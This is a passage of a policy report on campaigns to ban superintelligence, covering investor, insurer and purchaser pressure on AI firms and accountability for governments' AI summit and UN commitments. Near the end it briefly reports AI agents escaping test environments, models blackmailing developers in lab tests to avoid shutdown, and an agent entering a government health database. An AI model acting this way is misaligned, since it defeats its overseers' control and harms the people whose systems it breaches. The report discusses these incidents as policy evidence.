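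A ban covering both the United States and China would probably have to start with an American law. If Washington told China to stop while American companies carried on, Beijing would reasonably see the demand as a way to protect America's lead. Trump told the UN in September that he intends to keep that lead. Casar says that some opponents, including people in the technology industry, object to a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. Export controls would partly meet this objection, because the United States could slow foreign developers while stopping its own.

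## Investors, insurers and purchasers as pressure on AI companies

An AI developer needs money to build data centres, insurance to protect its directors and customers, and revenue to pay its bills. Campaigners who can't get a law passed could use material leverage on the company rather than the state, by asking investors, insurers and purchasers to withhold these unless it meets certain conditions.

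Campaigns to prohibit dangerous AI have hardly tried to put pressure on AI companies through investors, insurers and purchasers. In 2025 and 2026, nearly all such pressure came from people with other aims. The purchaser that pushed hardest, the Pentagon, wanted a developer to drop limits on its AI.

### The boycott of Nestlé

In the 1970s the Swiss food company Nestlé promoted infant formula in poor countries with free samples and saleswomen dressed as nurses. A mother who used the samples could lose her own milk and then have to buy formula she couldn't afford. Many families diluted it or mixed it with dirty water, and babies fell ill and died. The British charity War on Want described this in a 1974 pamphlet, *The Baby Killer*. Nestlé sued a Swiss group that published a translation called "Nestlé Kills Babies". Nestlé won, but the judge told the company to reconsider its marketing, and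 the trial spread the accusation much further.

An American group, the Infant Formula Action Coalition, called a boycott of Nestlé in July 1977. Nestlé didn't sell formula in the United States, so supporters stopped buying its coffee and chocolate. The boycott spread abroad, and in 1981 the World Health Organization's members adopted a code on marketing formula, with only the United States voting against it. Nestlé agreed in 1984 to follow the code, and the organisers called off the boycott.

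Campaigners resumed the boycott in 1988, accusing Nestlé of flooding hospitals with free formula, and some groups still maintain it. The code binds companies only where governments put it into law, and many have adopted only parts of it. The boycott therefore did much more to create a public standard than to make companies follow it.

Opponents of superintelligence lack some of the advantages that Nestlé's critics had. The main one is that Nestlé could give campaigners what they wanted and still sell formula, whereas a company that gave up superintelligence would be abandoning what it may regard as its whole future.

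### Shareholder votes on AI

Investors decide whether to buy a company's new shares or lend to it, and at what price. If enough of them refuse, the company has to build fewer data centres or train smaller models. But most share trades are between investors. Selling Alphabet shares to another investor takes no money from Alphabet, and can hurt it only by lowering the share price. In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), the finance scholars Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated that selling shares on ethical grounds has too little effect on companies' cost of capital to change what they build. They advised concerned investors to keep their shares and vote.

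Shareholders in American companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Most proposals are advisory, so a board may legally ignore even a majority vote. The table gives the share of votes in favour of the main AI proposals at three companies. The Alphabet figures come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells data from corporate filings. The rest come from *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote.

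| Company | What the proposal asked for | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | A report on meeting its climate goals despite AI's energy use | 20.1% | 18.4% |
| Alphabet | The same | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| Meta | The same | | 6.9% |
| Alphabet | A report on oversight of the data it uses to train AI | 12.3% | 12.2% |
| Meta | The same | 9.9% | 10.2% |
| Alphabet | A report on AI-generated misinformation | | 9.3% |
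| Alphabet | Formal responsibility for AI in the board's audit committee | | 3.7% |
| Alphabet | A report on AI and water use | | 1.5% |
| Amazon | An advisory council on AI and workers | | 0.001% |

Average support for AI proposals at these companies fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. At Microsoft's December 2024 meeting, about 36% of votes supported a report on AI training data. A year later, shareholders rejected every outside proposal.

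None of these proposals asked a company to stop or delay anything. Investors with climate aims filed the energy proposals. Andrea Ranger of Trillium Asset Management, quoted by Insurance Journal (2026), wanted a strategy that preserved both climate goals and "leadership in the AI economy". The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, filed the data proposals. The audit committee proposal came from the United Church of Canada's pension plan, and the text in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* justifies it partly by the risk of lawsuits and regulation. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025) reported that Alphabet's shareholders had already rejected three requests in 2025 for studies of AI's risks to free speech, public welfare and human rights. Amazon's shareholders rejected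 stronger board oversight of AI and human rights that year, according to GeekWire.

A defeated proposal can still have some effect. Alphabet created a board committee on risk and compliance in October 2025, then cited it as a reason to vote against the audit committee proposal. The analysis of Alphabet's meeting treats the new committee as a response to the proposal, but the timing doesn't prove it.

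Getting a proposal onto the ballot has also become harder. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, largely stopped reviewing companies' decisions to leave proposals out. Submissions across all companies fell from 951 in 2025 to about 789 in 2026. Amazon tried to exclude seven proposals in 2026, and none reached a vote.

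### How founders' votes cap an outside vote

Alphabet's ordinary Class A shares carry one vote each. Its Class B shares, which insiders hold almost entirely, carry ten. The most that outside shareholders could achieve in June 2026 follows from the number of shares:

1. There were 5,824 million Class A shares, with 5,824 million votes.
2. There were 836 million Class B shares, with 8,358 million votes.
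3. Together they had about 14,181 million votes, of which Class A held 41.1%.

If every Class A shareholder had supported a proposal and every Class B shareholder had opposed it, it would have failed with 41.1% of the vote. The actual limit was lower because some shareholders didn't vote. Shareholders cast 12,370 million votes on the training data proposal. If those included all the Class B votes, only 4,013 million came from Class A, so the proposal could have won at most 32.4% without Class B support.

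The proposal received 1,511 million votes, which is 12.2% of the total but about 38% of the Class A votes. The 38% is an upper estimate because it assumes that all Class B holders voted against the proposal.

The founders' votes therefore made the proposal look much less popular than it was, but it would have lost without them. By the same method, a proposal to give every share one vote would have passed with about 96% of the vote, while every AI proposal would still have lost. Campaigners have to persuade ordinary investors before founders' control becomes their main problem.

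Under SEC rules adopted in 2020, a company may also leave out a proposal that shareholders have voted on twice in five years if it won less than 15% the second time. Founders' votes count towards that total, so Alphabet may be able to drop the data proposal in 2027 despite its support among outside shareholders.

### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, gave an estimated price of $70 to $78 per share. The company set the price at $83 the next day. By the close of the sale, it and a few existing shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026), for a total of about $93.5 billion.

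Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the company's unusual warning that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in a 335-page document. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026).

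Buying Anthropic shares despite the danger disclosed in its prospectus isn't necessarily irrational. If AI killed everyone, an investor who had avoided the shares would be no better off than one who had bought them, so that danger gives nobody a selfish reason to avoid them. Campaigners can use the prospectus as evidence, but they can't expect disclosure alone to make it hard to raise money.

Anthropic's outside shareholders, like Alphabet's, can't outvote the founders. Its seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, however many shares the company issues. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the plan was meant to help insulate them from outside pressure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes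 the company's admission that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. Amazon and Google own non-voting shares.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of the company's directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and regards it as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

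These arrangements also protect Anthropic from investors who want it to move faster. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance profit against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. If the founders decided to slow down, shareholders would struggle to stop them. A campaign to change Anthropic's course would do better to persuade seven founders and a few trustees than thousands of investors.

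The listing does give campaigners some ways to press Anthropic. The company now has to publish regular accounts and disclose important risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Shareholders can file proposals, although someone who bought at the listing would normally need to hold $25,000 of shares for a year first.

Threatening to withhold capital would achieve little for now. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the sale. But it had committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power, so investors will have much more influence if its revenue falls short.

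### AI exclusions and AI policies

Insurers decide which risks to cover, at what price and on what conditions. A company without insurance may struggle to recruit directors, sign large contracts or borrow, so an insurer can demand safeguards in return for cover. If an insurer required an outside audit before each large training run, refusing cover would directly affect the company's decisions about developing AI.

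Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to approve exclusions for claims involving AI, although AIG said it had no plans to use them at that time. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, began offering optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies was broader and applied to almost any use of AI.

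Other insurers sell cover made for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that cover losses when an AI tool performs worse than promised. The AI Underwriting Company, a start-up in San Francisco, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. These policies suit losses such as those from a chatbot giving a customer the wrong price, and they pay out far less than a catastrophe would cost. The largest reported policy for a frontier developer is OpenAI's. The Financial Times put it at up to $300 million, though some of its sources said the figure was much lower.

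Insurers acted to avoid claims they couldn't predict, and none of the five prohibition campaigns has made them a main target. Climate campaigners have targeted insurers and persuaded dozens of them to restrict cover for coal projects. The richest AI developers could do without liability insurance, but the companies that build their data centres often borrow, and lenders want the buildings insured. Campaigners might therefore have more success with insurers of data centres than with insurers of AI models.

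### Why insurance leaves catastrophe unpriced

In theory, insurance could make developers pay in advance for the risk their AI systems create. If a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, the average loss is $10 million a year. A developer that paid this much in premiums would have a reason to make its system safer.

In practice the developer would pay much less. Suppose it has $20 billion in assets and an insurance policy with a $500 million limit. Limited liability means its owners can lose the company but not their other wealth.

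| Who bears the loss | If the disaster happens | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insurer | $0.5 billion | $50,000 |
| Developer and its owners | $20 billion | $2 million |
| Victims and taxpayers | $79.5 billion | $7.95 million |

The developer pays nothing for nearly 80% of the risk. The insurer bases its premium only on the $500 million it might have to pay out, so even a perfectly accurate premium would hardly reflect the damage from a catastrophe.

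A law could require the developer to insure the full $100 billion, but an insurer could not sell that policy for the average loss of $10 million a year. It might have to pay in the first year, and after a century it would have collected only $1 billion. Investors would have to keep $100 billion available, and if they wanted a return of 5% a year for risking it, the annual premium would be $5 billion, 500 times the average loss. Insurers normally avoid this problem by pooling many separate risks, which doesn't work well if one faulty model can harm thousands of policyholders at once. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that even the whole insurance industry may not "have sufficient capacity" for a catastrophic incident.

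A premium of $5 billion would put real pressure on developers, who might respond by asking the government to limit their liability. Congress gave the American nuclear industry such a limit in 1957. Reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund, now worth about $16 billion in total, and their liability for an accident generally stops there. The law helped companies build reactors. People who want superintelligence banned have reason to be wary of compulsory insurance with a liability cap, because it could make the AI industry easier to finance.

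The result also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the annual chance were 1 in 100, the average loss would be $1 billion a year instead of $10 million. Insurance could not compensate for extinction, because nobody would be left to claim. Anthropic, with well over $100 billion in cash, could probably pay for the disaster in the example, but not for one ten times as large.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

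Purchasers who refuse to buy from a developer reduce the revenue it can spend on research and computing power, and large customers have the largest effect. Ortutay reports that much of Anthropic's revenue depends on its distribution channels and a small number of customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft.

In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million and made similar agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic's terms forbade using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

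In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. Amodei argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. This objection is weaker than Stop Killer Robots' position, because more reliable AI could remove it.

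Hundreds of employees at Google and dozens at OpenAI supported Anthropic in an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. They asked their own leaders to refuse the same two uses, and argued that the government was trying to split the companies by making each fear that another would give in. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

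In letters dated 3 March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This was the first time the government had given an American company that designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

The courts reached different results because the Pentagon had used two laws, as Anthropic explained in its appeal brief:

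- **California:** Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation in March and struck it down on 27 August as illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, points out that she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.
- **Washington:** An appeals court considered the other designation, under a 2018 law on procurement security. In April it declined to suspend it, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

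The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but it can't impose the wider punishment that Lin blocked. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. Its petition argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

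The Pentagon did not get Anthropic to drop its limits. The contract was small compared with the $17.0 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026, more than 12 times the figure a year earlier. An investment firm linked to Donald Trump Jr. abandoned a planned investment of hundreds of millions of dollars, but Anthropic raised $65 billion from other investors in May.

Even so, the case is a bad precedent for campaigners who want red lines on military AI. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A smaller developer that depended on government contracts might conclude that it couldn't risk setting any limits.

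### The boycott of ChatGPT

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon boosted QuitGPT, a boycott that activists had started a few weeks earlier. They objected to immigration authorities' use of OpenAI's technology and to a large donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump group, but they did not call for a ban on superintelligence.

The effects were visible for a few days. The analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that American users uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. Downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13% that day, while downloads of Claude rose by 51%, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

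The boycott was small relative to OpenAI's size. Its organisers reported that more than 1.5 million people had taken part by early March, a figure that included people who only shared a message. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time, so OpenAI would have lost about 0.2% of them even if every participant had left.

The boycott may have affected OpenAI's conduct more than its revenue. Within days Sam Altman admitted that the agreement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance. The boycott probably contributed, but so did criticism from OpenAI's own staff, so it is unclear how much the lost customers mattered. Like Nestlé, OpenAI made a concession that let it keep selling the product.

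### Public purchasing rules

Governments can also ask for more safety through their contracts. An April 2025 White House memo requires civilian agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to stop using systems that don't meet minimum standards. The European Union has published model contract terms on risk management and human oversight, which public purchasers may adopt. In March 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to design certifications in which AI suppliers would describe their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations.

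All these rules concern the product the government buys, so a supplier could follow them all while using the revenue to develop superintelligence.

A stricter rule could bar contracts with any company working on superintelligence, but it would probably exclude most frontier developers and leave officials with weaker products. Such a rule might also be illegal if a US state adopted it. A Massachusetts law penalised bidders that did business in Burma, which had a military government, but the Supreme Court struck it down in 2000 because it conflicted with federal sanctions. A state could, with less legal risk, require suppliers to allow outside audits of their most capable models, including unreleased ones.

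Federal policy has been moving the other way. In March 2026, the agency that handles much of the government's civilian purchasing proposed contract terms that would let agencies use AI for any lawful purpose.

### Who applied the pressure, and why

| Action | Who took it | What they wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shareholder proposals | Climate and ethical investors, pension funds, conservative groups | Reports and board oversight |
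| AI exclusions | Insurers | Fewer unpredictable claims |
| Designation of Anthropic | The Pentagon | Freedom to use Claude for any lawful purpose |
| *We Will Not Be Divided* | Employees of Google and OpenAI | Refusal of two military uses |
| QuitGPT | Activists opposed to OpenAI's political ties | Customers to leave ChatGPT |
| Purchasing rules | Governments | Safer products for their own use |

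The employees came closest to a prohibition campaign, since they wanted their companies to observe two red lines. They were not part of Stop Killer Robots, although they opposed autonomous weapons, which are that campaign's main subject.

### Whether the business moves to a rival

Pressure on a single AI company mostly moves business to its competitors. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon said in June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work away from Anthropic's models. By the autumn it had stopped using them. People who left ChatGPT made Claude more popular. When one investment firm withdrew from Anthropic, other investors supplied far more money than the firm had planned to.

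Boycotts that move customers from one AI company to another help some campaigns more than others. Suppose a million people stop paying OpenAI $20 a month, which costs it $240 million a year, and 800,000 of them pay the same amount to another frontier developer with a better policy on military surveillance. That developer gains $192 million a year, which helps campaigners who want AI companies to refuse such work. Frontier developers as a group lose only $48 million, a fifth of the headline figure. The boycott therefore achieves much less for campaigners who want nobody to build superintelligence, and it gives more money to one of the companies building it.

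Insurers' exclusions are less likely to have this effect, because standard wording can apply to every developer at once. Large index funds own shares in Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, so they gain little when one takes customers from another, and a disaster would damage everything else they own. If the industry's risks are as large as Anthropic's prospectus suggests, these funds have a financial reason to want all of it to slow down. The low votes for much milder proposals show that few of them have acted on that reason.

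Campaigners could also choose a demand that doesn't reward a rival. The Nestlé boycott targeted one company but helped produce a code for the whole industry. An AI boycott could ask a company to support a binding ban, or to promise to stop if all other major developers did, as the hunger striker Michaël Trazzi asked of Google DeepMind. A company could agree without losing customers to a less careful competitor, and would have fewer excuses for refusing.

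## Holding governments to summit declarations and UN commitments

Any campaigner can check whether a government has kept the commitments it signed, while few can arrange a trade embargo or move a pension fund's money. Governments issued joint declarations on AI at four summits between 2023 and 2026 and adopted several more texts at the UN, and campaigners can use the promises in them for accountability politics. Campaigns to prohibit AI often quote these promises, but there is little sign that any government has been held to account for one.

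### From a promise to an answer

The tactic has six steps:

1. A government makes a public commitment.
2. Campaigners decide what would count as keeping it, in terms that somebody can measure.
3. They gather evidence of what the government has done.
4. They publish the promise and the evidence together.
5. They take the result to a forum where the government has to reply, such as a parliamentary committee or a review meeting.
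6. The government changes its conduct, disputes the evidence or disputes what it promised.

A campaign that stops after publishing its findings has only done monitoring. With AI, most of the difficulty comes earlier, when campaigners decide how to measure whether a government has kept a promise. Under a loose reading almost every government passes, but a strict one lets the government reply that it never promised so much.

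### How the Helsinki Accords became useful

In August 1975 the Soviet Union, the United States, Canada and nearly every European state signed the Helsinki Accords. Soviet leaders wanted other countries to accept Europe's post-war borders, and in return they agreed to respect human rights and make it easier for people to travel, marry foreigners and join relatives abroad. The Accords were not a treaty and set no penalties for breaking them.

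They did contain two practical provisions that turned out to matter. Each government had to publish the text at home, so Soviet citizens could read it in their newspapers. The signatories also agreed to meet in Belgrade in 1977 to review their progress, which gave critics a date and a forum.

In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten other dissidents founded the Moscow Helsinki Group. They collected complaints, including some from families whom officials would not let emigrate, matched each complaint with the provisions that officials had broken, and passed their reports to foreign embassies and journalists. The group wrote nearly 200 reports in six years. The US Congress created a commission that published many of them in English, and in Belgrade the American delegate, Arthur Goldberg, raised cases by name. Soviet delegates called this interference in their country's internal affairs,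 and the closing document hardly mentioned human rights.

The Soviet government arrested the monitors. A court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp, and the few members still free disbanded the group in 1982. The gains came much later. At a follow-up meeting in Vienna that ended in January 1989, the Soviet Union agreed to answer other states' questions about human rights cases. The political scientist Daniel Thomas argued in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the Accords also helped to end communist rule in Eastern Europe. Economic decline and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms also contributed, so it is hard to say how much the Accords did.

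Weak words became useful in this case because a review was scheduled, local people gathered evidence, and foreign governments were willing to read it out. Each AI summit has had a new host and new themes, and none has formally reviewed what governments did about the previous declaration.

### Shadow reports and the Landmine Monitor

Governments that join a UN human rights treaty must report every few years to a committee of independent experts. NGOs can send the committee a shadow report, their own account of whether the government has kept its commitments. The experts, who have little capacity to investigate, draw on these reports when they question the government's delegation in public. They then publish their conclusions and usually ask for a written update on the most urgent points.

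There is some evidence that holding governments to their commitments works. In a 2019 study of reviews under the UN Convention against Torture, Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons found that torture tended to become less common in states that were reviewed repeatedly. But governments that keep taking part may already be more willing to improve, and statistical methods can only partly correct for this.

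The UN Human Rights Council also reviews the whole human rights record of every UN member about every five years, and NGOs can contribute. But the Council can't get answers from a government that doesn't attend, and the United States stayed away from its own review in November 2025.

The Landmine Monitor is a closer model for a prohibition campaign. The 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines has no permanent inspectorate, so the International Campaign to Ban Landmines set up its own monitoring network in 1998 and published the first annual report the next year. Its researchers compare governments' declarations with evidence from other sources. This is fairly easy because the treaty requires members to destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear mined areas within ten, though the other members can grant more time for clearance. Members also meet every year, which provides a regular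 forum for the findings.

This method got a response from Yemen. Government forces laid mines near the capital in 2011, and campaigners and journalists documented the casualties. In November 2013 the government admitted that it had violated the Mine Ban Treaty, and it later reported to the other members. Yemen accepted that it owed an explanation, which no government has done over an AI summit declaration.

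### What governments have promised on AI

The table lists the main promises, with the words that commit governments to something.

| Text | Who accepted it | What they promised | Date, actor and test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UNESCO Recommendation, November 2021 | All 193 members at the time | AI "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes" | Actor, partial test |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | To support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research" on frontier AI safety | None is clear |
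| General Assembly resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Adopted without a vote | To "refrain from or cease the use of" AI that cannot comply with human rights law | Actor, partial test |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU; China attended but didn't sign | To work on risk thresholds, with the "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" | Date, weak test |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Adopted without a vote | To create a UN scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI | Actor, clear test |
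| Paris Statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China; the US and Britain declined | To make AI "safe, secure and trustworthy", among other qualities | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US, Britain and China | To pursue voluntary schemes for sharing AI's benefits | None |

Governments kept the only promise that could be clearly tested, which was to create new UN bodies. Procedure changed before policy, as Keck and Sikkink's five stages would suggest.

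The US and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit statement for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, while the British government complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and didn't adequately address national security. A government may therefore refuse to sign because it wants less regulation or because it wants a more serious text.

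Resolution 78/265 is the closest the whole UN has come to accepting a prohibition, although General Assembly resolutions aren't legally binding. A campaign against mass surveillance could quote it in a submission to the Human Rights Council. But the resolution covers only systems that are "impossible" to operate lawfully or that pose "undue risks" to human rights. An interior ministry can nearly always describe a lawful use for its cameras and call any remaining risk justified. The resolution also doesn't mention superintelligence.

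Campaigners have to report such promises accurately, because governments will exploit any exaggeration. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* write that all 193 UNESCO member states have adopted a prohibition on social scoring and mass surveillance. The count is correct, but the United States was not a member in 2021, so American officials can fairly answer that their country never voted for the prohibition. The organisers also list Vance among leaders who have voiced support for "binding international guardrails", which is hard to reconcile with what he told the Paris summit.

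### Scoring Britain on the Seoul thresholds

A threshold here is a level of risk or AI capability above which a model would be too dangerous without better safeguards. The ministers in Seoul wanted to identify such thresholds and have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Companies separately pledged in Seoul to set their own thresholds.

Britain is a good government to test, because it co-hosted the Seoul summit and its AI Security Institute had been examining frontier models since 2023. An entry in a shadow report might look like this:

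| Part of the entry | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Promise | To identify thresholds for severe risk, with the ambition of developing proposals before the Paris summit |
| Measurable reading | By 10 February 2025, Britain had published at least one threshold that a tester could apply to a model |
| Evidence in its favour | The institute tested frontier models, and held a conference in San Francisco in November 2024 on companies' safety frameworks |
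| Evidence against it | Britain does not appear to have published a threshold of its own by the deadline, and the Paris Statement contained none |
| Score | Partly kept |
| Question for the minister | What test result would lead Britain to oppose the release of a model? |

A British official could dispute this score without disputing any of the evidence:

- **"Ambition"** describes an aim, so a government that tried and failed has still kept its word.
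- **"Developing"** could cover a confidential draft that nobody outside the government has seen.
- **"For consideration"** means that no government had to adopt the result.
- **The ministers promised collectively**, so each country can say that it was waiting for the others.
- **"Severe"** has no agreed measure, so two governments could set very different thresholds and both comply.

Britain kept its promise on the official's reading and broke it on a strict one, so the verdict depends mostly on who is judging. EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act, which already contained a threshold based on computing power, on 21 May 2024, the day before the ministers issued their statement. The EU could therefore claim to have fully kept its promise through a rule it had finished negotiating before it made the promise.

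Ministers could have written a promise that outsiders could check. For instance, each government could have agreed to publish, by 1 February 2025, which test results would lead it to oppose a model's release, and to name the official responsible for deciding. It would have been much harder to get 27 countries to sign such a promise.

The question in the last row may be more useful than the score. British ministers have to answer written questions from members of Parliament, and ControlAI already briefs many of them, so it could easily ask a member to submit the question this month. A vague reply would at least show that Britain has no public threshold, and campaigners could quote it when ministers next attend a summit.

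### Existing trackers of state commitments

Several organisations publish comparisons of governments' AI policies, and the main ones are below.

| Tracker | Who runs it | What it measures | Governments' part in it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI and Democratic Values Index | Center for AI and Digital Policy | About 80 countries on 12 questions, including whether they have endorsed and carried out international AI principles | No known public reply to a score |
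| Global Index on Responsible AI | Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation with African roots | Laws, government action and civil society work in 138 countries (2024 edition) | No known public reply to a score |
| AGILE Index | Researchers in Beijing led by Yi Zeng | AI development, risks and governance in 40 countries (2025 edition) | No known public reply to a score |
| G7 compliance reports | G7 Research Group, University of Toronto | How far each member has kept selected summit promises, from −1 to +1 | The group invites comments before publication |
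| AI policy database | OECD | National policies, without scores | Governments supply many of the entries |
| Readiness assessments | UNESCO | How prepared a country is to follow the 2021 Recommendation | Governments take part voluntarily |
| State positions on autonomous weapons | Automated Decision Research, part of Stop Killer Robots | Whether each state supports a treaty | It relies on governments' own statements |

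Other rankings, such as Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index, measure how well governments can use AI, which says little about their promises.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy publishes the best-known index that covers commitments. A government earns points for endorsing a set of principles as well as for carrying them out, so it can raise its score just by signing. The Toronto reports use a better method, because researchers assess one promise at a time and explain the standard for each score. But the reports cover only some of the G7's promises, and China isn't a G7 member.

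Nobody appears to score governments promise by promise on the declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi. Marc Rotenberg, Rachel Adams and Yi Zeng, who lead the organisations or teams behind the first three indexes, could do it together. They already know each other, and all three signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. A joint project would have researchers in the United States, Africa and China, which would help answer accusations of national bias. Critics would still say that its leaders favour prohibitions, so it would need to publish its evidence in full.

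### The UN meetings of July and September 2026

Nothing in the stated purpose of the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives anyone the right to question a government about an earlier promise. The UN describes that purpose as discussing cooperation and sharing best practices and lessons learned. Governments met in Geneva for the first session on 6 and 7 July 2026. The proposed themes were AI's social and economic effects, gaps in countries' capacity, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. Prohibition was not a separate theme.

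The meeting mostly produced new commitments. Hickok and colleagues report that António Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a network for sharing AI skills, a global fund and a scheme for environmental transparency. A campaign could monitor all four, starting with which governments join. The next session is in New York in May 2027.

On 7 September the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, asked the countries that host AI developers or belong to their supply chains to agree on international red lines. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, quotes him as saying that everyone acknowledges the need for governance, "but where is the action?" Türk also told the Human Rights Council that AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, "is AI that is too powerful".

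Türk's standard is unusually concrete for a UN official. If states adopted it as a red line, some existing systems would already have crossed it. OpenAI's agents had escaped their testing environment two months before his statement, and researchers had seen blackmail in laboratory tests of several companies' models. His statement does not commit any government, but campaigners can now ask each government whether it agrees with him.

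Two weeks later the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France called the meeting, and Yoshua Bengio briefed the ambassadors alongside the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Bengio rejected the companies' argument that competition keeps them from slowing down, saying, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

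The speakers proposed several measures that governments could turn into testable promises. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them. The Center on International Cooperation notes that Australia's prime minister disclosed that same day that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, which showed the need for such reporting. Dario Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. States have already promised in the Biological Weapons Convention not to develop these weapons by any means, so his proposal would add little for governments unless it came with the verification he also asked for.

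The United States and China took opposite positions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also argued that rapid progress was no reason to pause, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). American policy had barely changed in a year. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* records that in September 2025 Kratsios told the Council the US would "totally reject" centralised control and global governance of AI.

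China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for cooperation and for giving development and security equal weight. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarised this as support for shared global governance. Fu's statement set no limits on Chinese developers, even though it makes China sound like the better target for accountability politics. Campaigners would need to ask what China would accept under shared governance, such as foreign inspectors in its data centres. Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls.

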